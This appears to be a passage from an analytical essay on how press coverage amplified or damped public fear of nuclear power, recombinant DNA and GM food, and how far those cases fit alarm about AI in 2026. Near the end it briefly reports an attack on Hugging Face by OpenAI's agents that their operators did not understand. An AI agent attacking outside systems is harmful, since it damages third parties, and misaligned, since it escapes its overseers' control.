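Nuclear power scored high on both. Radiation is invisible and may cause cancer decades later, and people living near a plant can't control it the way they control a car. Bicycles scored low on both, although people die in bicycle accidents every year. The risk experts' rankings, by contrast, closely followed annual deaths.

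The public's ranking wasn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who knows the death toll is small can still object to a tiny chance of losing a whole region to contamination.

Slovic also explained why an accident's effects can have little to do with its casualties. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families, because everyone understands trains. But even a small accident in an unfamiliar system may be a sign that worse ones are coming. At Three Mile Island, trained operators failed for hours to understand what their own reactor was doing, and that sign deserved attention.

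Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, turned this into a broader theory in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They compared society to an amplifier that can turn the response to a hazard up or down. Three Mile Island illustrates each step of their theory.

1. An event produces information about a hazard. Here it was a stuck valve, a damaged core and a stream of instrument readings.
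2. People and organisations pass the information on, and each selects and alters some of it. Kasperson and colleagues call them "stations". They include scientists, agencies and activists as well as reporters. On the third day, for example, officials at the NRC learned of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirem an hour. The reading came from directly above the plant's vent, but it matched a figure they had just calculated for people on the ground, so they recommended an evacuation.
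3. Audiences interpret what reaches them with the help of their values, mental shortcuts and memories. Cinemas had been showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, for less than two weeks.
4. People act on their interpretation. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, about 3,400 people in all. Well over 100,000 left.
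5. Their reaction has consequences of its own, which spread like ripples. The undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985, regulators wrote new rules for plants throughout the country, and communities far from Pennsylvania began to question their own.

It would be wrong to blame the evacuation on the press alone. No journalist made the mistake over the radiation reading, and officials briefly recommended an evacuation.

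The theory also covers stations that weaken the signal, which fairly describes the local outlets that ignored the reactor's earlier problems.

The theory is more useful for tracing how a reaction grew than for showing that it was too large, because the comparison with an amplifier is weak. An engineer can measure an amplifier's input, but nobody has an agreed figure for how much alarm Three Mile Island deserved. The response was enormous relative to the number of radiation deaths, but it looks much more reasonable given what investigators learned about the training of operators.

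### Did journalists misrepresent the experts?

The political scientists Stanley Rothman and S. Robert Lichter surveyed American scientists in the early 1980s and found that nearly nine in ten thought nuclear power should be developed, though many wanted it done slowly. Cohen and Lichter (1983), in *Nuclear Power*, pointed out that most experts had remained strong supporters while public opposition grew, and argued that the mass media had played an important part in the change. After Chernobyl, Lichter and Rothman, in *Whose `expert' views on nuclear power?*, complained that the evening news was again featuring long-standing critics such as Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, and doubted that such people spoke for most of the energy community.

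If experts were divided nine to one, interviewing one from each side would mislead viewers unless the reporter mentioned the majority. But the surveys aren't enough to determine whom reporters should have interviewed. Many energy specialists worked in the industry or hoped to, so their confidence wasn't disinterested. Critics in the minority had also been right before. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists helped to expose doubts about emergency cooling systems that some of the government's own reactor engineers shared. A reporter could not have learned whether those systems worked from a poll of scientists' general attitudes.

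Rothman and Lichter had also surveyed journalists' political views, and in 1985 the sociologist Herbert Gans objected that private opinions are poor evidence of what someone puts in a news story. The Kemeny Commission's count supports Gans on this point, at least for the first week of the crisis, when reporters who may have disliked nuclear power still filled their stories with reassurance from officials.

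### Fukushima and the return of support

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and television around the world showed explosions at its reactor buildings. If frightening coverage permanently changes public opinion, this coverage should have completed the turn against nuclear power that began with Three Mile Island.

Coverage of the 2011 Fukushima accident at first seemed to turn people against nuclear power. SEJ's *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis* reports that American support for more nuclear power fell from 47 per cent in October 2010 to 39 per cent after the accident. Opposition increased in much of the world, and Germany closed eight reactors within months and its last three in 2023. But opposition saw no sustained rise in France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country, and British opinion also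 held fairly steady. Since people in all these countries had seen pictures of the same explosions, what they already thought of nuclear power and what their politicians did next must account for much of the difference.

In Gallup's polls, American support for nuclear energy then recovered from 44 per cent in 2016, the lowest figure in the series, to 61 per cent in 2025, close to the highest. The low point came five years after Fukushima, at a time when fuel was cheap. This resembles Bisconti's account of 1982, in which support fell once people no longer felt they needed the power.

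Coverage had changed as well. Nisbet describes how the Bush administration and the industry promoted nuclear power as a "middle way" to energy independence and lower carbon emissions. By 2014 the New York Times was calling reactors "a vital source of clean energy in a warming world", according to Physics Today's *New York Times wants you to want nuclear energy* (2014). Its editors accepted that the dangers were real, but considered the damage from fossil fuels worse. More recently, demand for electricity has strengthened the case for nuclear power, as the title of Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears, but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them* suggests. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft.

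The recovery in support for nuclear power shows that fear of a technology can fade, or at least that a stronger concern can outweigh it. It doesn't show that coverage was harmless, because favourable coverage may have helped bring support back, and younger adults don't remember the 1979 accident. It also counts against the simplest version of the volume theory, since nuclear power gained supporters while its revival was in the news.

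Some of the old dread of nuclear power remains. Naked Capitalism's *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* (2019) describes research by Ahmed Abdulla, Parth Vaishnav and colleagues, who asked people to choose a mix of power sources. Those who knew which source was nuclear chose about 40 per cent less of it than those who saw its risks but not its name. The researchers suggest planning around this reluctance, for example by planning for 60 plants if the cheapest way to cut emissions were to build 100.

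### What stopped the reactors

Nuclear power in the United States seems to have begun its decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and the news coverage that followed. Orders for new plants peaked at close to 50 a year in 1973 and 1974, according to an account by a supporter of nuclear power, published by the Hoover Institution. Orders then collapsed, and the last ones for decades came in 1978. Representative Edward Markey nevertheless said in 1997 that nuclear power in the country had "died at Three Mile Island", in a clip that Retro Report includes.

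Financial problems caused much of the collapse. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the oil crisis, interest rates rose, and plants took longer and cost more to build than utilities had planned. Lanouette gives the example of Diablo Canyon in California, which took 17 years and cost $5.6 billion. Good Morning America concludes that "the dollar, not the fear of accidents" did the most damage.

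Cost and fear are not entirely separate, however. Leonard Rifas, writing about editorial cartoons, notes that the anti-nuclear movement won tighter regulations, which made plants more expensive to build and run. A determined minority could do this while most Americans still supported nuclear power. Some construction costs may therefore have resulted from public pressure, and news coverage may have added to that pressure, though nobody has a convincing figure for how much. Some of the added cost also came from rules that corrected real faults, because the earlier plants were less safe than their builders had thought.

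The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how the causes combined. Its owners spent 12 years and $4.2 billion on it, by Lanouette's figures. After Three Mile Island, federal rules required a workable evacuation plan, and local officials, under pressure from frightened residents, refused to take part in one. The finished plant never went into commercial operation. Coverage can account for some of the residents' fear, but the accident led to the evacuation rule, and the plant was already over budget before the accident.

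The recent revival is a cleaner test because public support has returned and the government has offered subsidies. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) counts four new reactors that resulted from subsidies in a 2005 energy law. Builders abandoned two during construction, and the other two entered service in 2023 and 2024 after repeated delays and major cost overruns.

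## What did coverage of genetic engineering do, and how far do the comparisons with AI hold?

The effect of news coverage is easier to isolate for genetic engineering than for nuclear power, because reactor accidents could have changed opinion on their own. No disaster put genetic engineering on the front pages, yet British opinion turned against genetically modified (GM) food within about three years, while leading American publications remained friendly to the technology for decades. The field also began with a warning from its own researchers, just as some of the alarm about AI has come from AI researchers.

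### A warning from the laboratory

By the early 1970s biologists had learned to join genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They hoped to use it to make drugs, such as insulin produced by bacteria. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that they were also terrified of accidentally creating new diseases.

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the danger of recombinant DNA experiments. Their open letter, which appeared in *Science* that July, asked researchers everywhere to suspend the riskiest ones, such as those that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium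 in the history of science.

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had little data on the dangers. They concluded, over the objections of some prominent participants, that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health then issued.

The organisers had let journalists in, and the argument soon spread beyond scientists. Some legislators wanted to control the research, while activists and even some scientists wanted to ban it. The magazine Distillations describes the national debate as "at times, decidedly unscientific". James Watson, who had helped write the letter, now called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". By 1977 the controversy left Berg hardly any time for research.

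The scientists doing the experiments feared an epidemic before any newspaper did, so reporters didn't invent the danger behind Time's headline "Doomsday: Tinkering with Life", even though it looks like typical press hysteria. If the headline distorted anything, it overstated the certainty of the evidence. Berg's group had asked for time to find out whether the danger was real, and "doomsday" suggests that they already knew.

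No such epidemic followed, which could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. The second explanation is more likely, though nobody could have known this in 1974. Regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, and decades of more ambitious genetic engineering followed without the feared outbreaks.

### Good press in America

American coverage didn't stay alarmed for long. *Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) analysed the *New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999 and found the coverage "overwhelmingly positive", emphasising scientific progress and economic prospects. Attention rose and fell with major scientific announcements. Ethics and controversy became more prominent only in the late 1990s, when scientists and politicians were arguing about cloning.

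Even a failure of regulation did little to change this. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, had got into human food. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes how he sent taco shells to a laboratory, then searched a newspaper database for a sympathetic reporter and found one at the *Washington Post*. Food companies recalled millions of boxes of taco shells and similar products. In December it emerged that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that StarLink was contaminating the food supply.

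Editors mostly gave the story to business and science reporters, who wrote about the industry and its regulators, even though a hidden danger in a children's snack and an agency that had known for three years seemed ideal material for a scandal. The story also competed for attention with the disputed presidential election of 2000. Coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but was still modest compared with coverage of other subjects, and polls showed little or no effect on public concern.

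Nisbet and Huge think that where officials make decisions affects how journalists cover them. When an agency handles an issue by consulting scientists and companies, specialist reporters write technical stories about it. Once a dispute moves to Congress or the White House, political reporters take over, and the arguments shift from evidence to ethics and blame.

Decades of favourable coverage didn't make Americans confident about GM food, however. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, only 37 per cent of the public thought it was safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of scientists. People may not have worried about it much day to day, but they had doubts when pollsters asked.

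### A potato experiment and a newspaper war

British shoppers at first accepted GM food. In the mid-1990s two supermarket chains sold GM tomato paste without much trouble. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament of the coverage in early 1999, attributes the change in mood to two events in 1996. In March the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In the autumn, shipments of American soya began to arrive with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy the tomato paste, which was labelled, but they couldn't avoid GM soya that nobody had separated or labelled.

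In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had stunted rats and damaged their immune systems. No other scientists had reviewed the work, and the institute suspended him.

On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* published a letter supporting Pusztai from about 20 scientists, which an environmental organisation had arranged. GM food was the lead story in the national press and on television and radio for the next eight to ten days. Durant and Lindsey called this a "media storm".

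The papers' coverage varied enormously, as their headlines on the same subjects show.

| Subject | Paper campaigning against GM food | Other paper |
|---|---|---|
| The scientists' letter | "GM food critic is vindicated" (*Independent*) | "Scientists back critic of gene modified potatoes" (*Times*) |
| Tony Blair, the prime minister, says he eats GM food | "The Prime Monster" (*Mirror*) | "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods" (*Telegraph*) |
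| A report on wildlife | "Gene crops could spell extinction for birds" (*Guardian*) | "Wildlife risks to be investigated" (*Times*) |

Durant and Lindsey found that the newspapers that had chosen to campaign against GM food, openly or in effect, raised most of the new accusations and printed nearly all the frightening headlines. The other papers followed the story as it developed. The campaigning papers included the *Guardian* and the *Independent on Sunday* as well as the *Daily Mail* and the *Express*, so sensationalism was not limited to the tabloids.

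Specialists had little control over the coverage. Political reporters wrote about a third of the news stories, while science and technology reporters wrote about a tenth, and none on the two days when the controversy broke. Some errors were serious. The *Guardian* wrongly claimed that Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, owned the rights to the gene that Pusztai feared had harmed the rats. The rights belonged to the biotechnology company Monsanto, and the paper's editor had to apologise the next day.

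Competition for readers helps to explain the campaigns. The *Mail* and the *Express*, rivals for circulation, tried to outdo each other in opposing "Frankenstein food". But Durant and Lindsey doubt that editors would have started campaigns if they hadn't expected readers to agree. An unpopular campaign can harm a paper, as the *Sunday Times* had found when it disputed the accepted view of the cause of AIDS. On this account, the scientists' letter only triggered a process in which public worry and press coverage increased each other.

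Earlier reassurances about beef made the alarm over GM food more believable. Before the storm, a quarter of the articles on GM food mentioned BSE or a related subject. When a BBC correspondent explained on the radio that supporters of GM food considered the science well understood, the presenter, John Humphrys, replied, "they told us that about BSE".

### What was wrong with the experiment

Checking Pusztai's claim took longer than reporting it. The Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) found no convincing evidence that the potatoes had harmed the rats. Six independent specialists examined the available data for the review, and the society published their conclusions in June, four months after the surge in news coverage.

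The GM potatoes contained almost 20 per cent less protein than the ordinary ones. Rats that ate them for a long time therefore needed extra protein, and any difference in their organs might have come from the diet rather than the gene. As far as the reviewers could tell, the people measuring the organs also knew which rats had eaten which potatoes, so their expectations might have affected the measurements. With few animals and many comparisons, chance findings were likely.

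The society added that a lack of evidence of harm did not rule harm out, and that even a perfect experiment on one potato could not show whether GM foods in general were safe. "Each GM food must be assessed individually," it wrote.

Eight months after the *Independent* announced that Pusztai had been vindicated, the *Lancet*, a medical journal, published a revised version of part of the work. Its editor, Richard Horton, said this was "not a vindication of Pusztai's earlier claims", according to a news report reposted by IATP, an American farm policy institute. edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research* reports the society's objection that the experiment still had no control group of rats on a low-protein diet.

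### What happened to opinion

For *The media and genetically modified foods* (2002), Frewer, Miles and Marsh surveyed attitudes before, during and after the heavy reporting of spring 1999. People saw more risk in GM food as reporting increased and less as it declined, as the theory of social amplification predicts. But the benefits they saw in it fell and did not recover. Trust in the regulators didn't change, perhaps because BSE had already damaged it.

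The combination matters because a person's fear can subside without their view of the benefits recovering. Suppose, with invented scores, that a shopper rates the benefits of GM food at 6 out of 10 and the risks at 4. During the intense coverage, the scores become 4 and 6. A year later the risk score has returned to 4, but the benefit score is still 4. The shopper is no more afraid than before the coverage but has lost the reason to buy the product. A pollster who asked only about fear would conclude that the coverage had no lasting effect.

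Frewer and colleagues call the loss of perceived benefit permanent. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, which summarises their work, reports only that it lasted at least a year. Unlike the Dutch study of ChatGPT coverage, their study could detect a change that affected everybody, because it followed opinion through the controversy, but it had no unexposed group for comparison. Supermarkets were withdrawing GM products and politicians were quarrelling at the same time, and either could have changed people's minds. Still, GM food had not poisoned anyone that spring, so coverage is a likelier cause here than it was at Three Mile Island.

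Durant and Lindsey conclude that British opinion moved from cautious approval in 1996 to sceptical disapproval by late 1999. But opposition also grew in places without Britain's newspaper war, where the *Daily Mail*'s coverage can't explain it. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* cites a 2016 survey in which more than 60 per cent of Poles opposed the production and sale of GM food. In a Chinese survey that year, nearly 14 per cent of people thought the technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China.

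Europeans never rejected genetic engineering as a whole. *Europeans and biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) reported on a Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's regular opinion surveys. According to IISD's *Eurobarometer publishes survey on attitudes of Europeans toward biotechnologies*, people had strong reservations about moving genes between species but were slightly in favour of moving them within a species if the food was labelled. They approved of gene therapy and stem cell research under strict laws.

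News coverage had differed in a similar way. *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (Marks et al., 2007) reports that earlier research suggested coverage of agricultural biotechnology had become more negative in the late 1990s, while the few studies of medical biotechnology found more positive coverage. The coverage may have shaped opinion, but journalists and the public could also both have been reacting to how visible the benefits were. Patients can see the point of a new treatment, whereas the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers, and shoppers couldn't tell the resulting food from any other.

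The biotechnology industry and opponents of GM food both found good news in the 2010 Eurobarometer survey. In Bionity's *EuropaBio Responds to the Eurobarometer on Biotechnology 2010*, the industry lobby group EuropaBio called the findings "very encouraging" and put approval of agricultural biotechnology at around 40 per cent. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, stressed in *Eurobarometer* (2010) that strong support had fallen to 5 per cent. The figures needn't conflict, since people can approve of the technology without strongly supporting it.

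People may still dislike GM food, but it has since become a less prominent worry. In EFSA's *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025), the four most common worries about food were pesticides, drug and hormone residues in meat, additives and microplastics.

### Opponents who overrated their knowledge

The evidence on whether ignorance causes fear is also better for GM food than for AI. In December 2017 researchers asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it. They then judged 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "electrons are smaller than atoms". The strongest opponents of GM food scored lowest on the science statements but rated their understanding of GM food highest.

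The gap in knowledge was real but modest. Based on the overall trend, the most extreme opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition, on a scale from −45 to +45. They rated their own understanding of GM food about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, also based on the trend. In similar surveys in France and Germany, stronger opponents also thought they knew more, but the decline in actual knowledge was too small to rule out chance.

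The surveys didn't measure what people had read, so they can't show whether news coverage made anyone ignorant or overconfident. But they do weaken the evidence that knowing more about AI makes people more worried about it. In the polls on AI and extinction, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than others, but they may not actually have known more. In the American survey on GM food, people with mild views judged their own knowledge fairly accurately, and those who thought they knew more did score higher. Among the most extreme opponents, those who thought they knew more scored lower. To tell knowledge from confidence, polls about AI would need to test people's knowledge as well as ask them to rate it.

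The pattern may not apply to AI. When the same researchers asked about climate change, they found no clear link between knowledge and rejection of the scientific consensus. They think people follow their political camp on such a divisive issue, regardless of how much they know. American liberals and conservatives have begun to diverge on AI too. AI also lacks the kind of consensus that made it possible to say which side of the GM debate was wrong.

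### How well the precedents fit AI

No single precedent resembles AI in every respect that matters.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1970s | GM food, Britain, 1999 | Nuclear power | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Researchers in the field | Campaign groups, newspapers and a few scientists | Activists and some specialists | Researchers and executives in the industry, as well as outside critics |
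| Did specialists agree? | No, and they had few data | Most came to consider approved foods safe | Most supported it | No |
| Did people knowingly use it? | No | Seldom | Only as ordinary electricity | Yes, many of them daily |
| Had there been a visible accident? | No | No | Yes | Yes, but nothing like Chernobyl |
| How the news spread | Magazines, newspapers and television | National papers, which broadcasters followed | Television and newspapers | Social feeds, video and news sites |

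The alarm about AI most resembles the alarm about recombinant DNA, because both came from people in the field. Jacob Coxon's supporters organised publicity for him, much as an environmental group had organised the letter about Pusztai, but Coxon had built such systems himself and senior people in the industry agreed with him. Insiders know things that newspaper campaigners don't. In 1974, though, Berg's group asked its colleagues to stop and they did, whereas the AI companies were still racing when Coxon resigned. That can make the companies' warnings look less sincere, but it could also mean that no company dares to stop alone. Academic biologists, with far less money at stake, found that problem easier to solve.

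The second comparison, agreement among specialists, matters most for judging journalists. A reporter who gives a critic and a defender of GM food equal space will mislead readers, since 88 per cent of scientists considered it safe. The surveys of nuclear experts gave some support to a similar complaint about nuclear coverage. The complaint doesn't apply to AI, because researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. A story that quotes both worried and unworried experts is probably closer to the truth than one that leaves either out. The GM consensus also concerned foods that scientists could test by feeding them to animals, whereas nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

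Personal use should make opinion about AI harder to change than opinion about GM food. The British lost sight of the benefits of GM food, probably in part because they had never noticed any. People who get useful help from a chatbot every day can compare headlines with their own experience, and trying AI did make British participants more positive about it in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues. But enthusiasm about the benefits may not reduce fear of the risks, since frequent users of AI were more worried about extinction than people who never used it. Opinion may also depend on whether people choose to use the technology. Opening a chatbot is a choice, as buying GM tomato paste was, but people who get an AI answer above every web search, or whose employer screens job applicants with AI, are more like the shoppers who couldn't avoid GM soya.

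The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is more like Three Mile Island than anything in the history of GM food. The damage was limited, but the people in charge had misunderstood what their own system was doing, which was a reason to expect more trouble. StarLink is a reason not to assume that such an event will change opinion by itself. The agents attacked in July 2026, but the media storm came in September, after a resignation letter gave reporters a person to interview and politicians something to respond to. GM food had followed the same course, with worry building for two years before a letter set off a media storm.

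Nisbet and Huge's model predicts that coverage will become more dramatic and offer less technical explanation once politicians join in, as they did within days of Coxon's post. If the British case is a guide, political journalists then wrote much of the coverage, though nobody appears to have counted.

The old cases are least helpful for understanding distribution. In 1999 a handful of editors could decide to campaign, and critics knew whom to blame. The *Guardian* could also print its apology where readers of the original error were likely to see it. Coxon's thread reached a huge audience within a day without an editor, and people who saw a fake Moltbook screenshot would not necessarily have seen the correction. Media storms may now start faster and leave more errors behind. They may also end sooner, because new topics quickly replace old ones in feeds. Frewer and colleagues' results are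 a reason to track what people think of AI's benefits after a storm, as well as how frightened they are.

### What past panics can and can't prove

These histories show that heavy coverage and public alarm are poor evidence of danger, because both can grow from a bad experiment on rats. That gives some support to the argument that people panicked about recombinant DNA, reactors and GM food, that those fears proved exaggerated, and that fears about AI are probably exaggerated too. But the histories are much less useful for judging whether a particular warning is true.

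The list of past panics leaves out the warnings that proved right. Suppose scientists issued 100 serious warnings about new technologies and 30 proved right. People would remember those 30 as disasters, scandals or successful reforms, and many of the other 70 as panics. Anyone who studied only the famous panics would find that none came true, even though 30 per cent of all the warnings did. A fair track record would include every warning, but it would be hard to compile because nobody keeps a list of the ones the public ignored.

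Even an accurate track record would be only a starting point for judging warnings about AI. Pusztai's claim failed because his rats had different diets and his statistics were unsound, and neither fault bears on what an AI agent will do. The Royal Society's reviewers insisted that findings about one potato can't settle the safety of another crop, so they can't settle the safety of software either. Critics of the AI warnings have to address the weaknesses of those warnings, such as contrived tests and probabilities with no clear basis.

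Leaded petrol shows how an early warning can go wrong in the other direction. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill after making tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Some had hallucinated, and newspapers called the product "loony gas". Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had discovered the additive's use in engines, washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that it was safe. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol.

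The coverage was as lurid as any about Frankenstein food, but it focused on the poisoned workers. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the general public. He warned that lead from exhaust would poison people so slowly that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, though it called for further research. The existing bans then ended, and coverage declined.

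Henderson was right. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and the lead in Americans' blood then fell by more than three-quarters in about 15 years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The frightening stories of 1924 described a real danger that better factories could control, but the calm that followed hid a much larger one. The headlines were alarmist, but anyone who dismissed the affair as a press panic would have badly misjudged the danger of lead.

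Neither the history of leaded petrol nor the dispute over Pusztai's potatoes can establish whether today's warnings about AI are true. It is more useful to compare who could check the claims in each case. Pusztai's claims reached six independent reviewers within a year of the broadcast. For about four decades after 1926, companies that profited from leaded petrol paid for most of the research into its safety, and outsiders had little evidence to contradict them. AI companies likewise hold most of the evidence about their strongest systems, and even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for access to its records.
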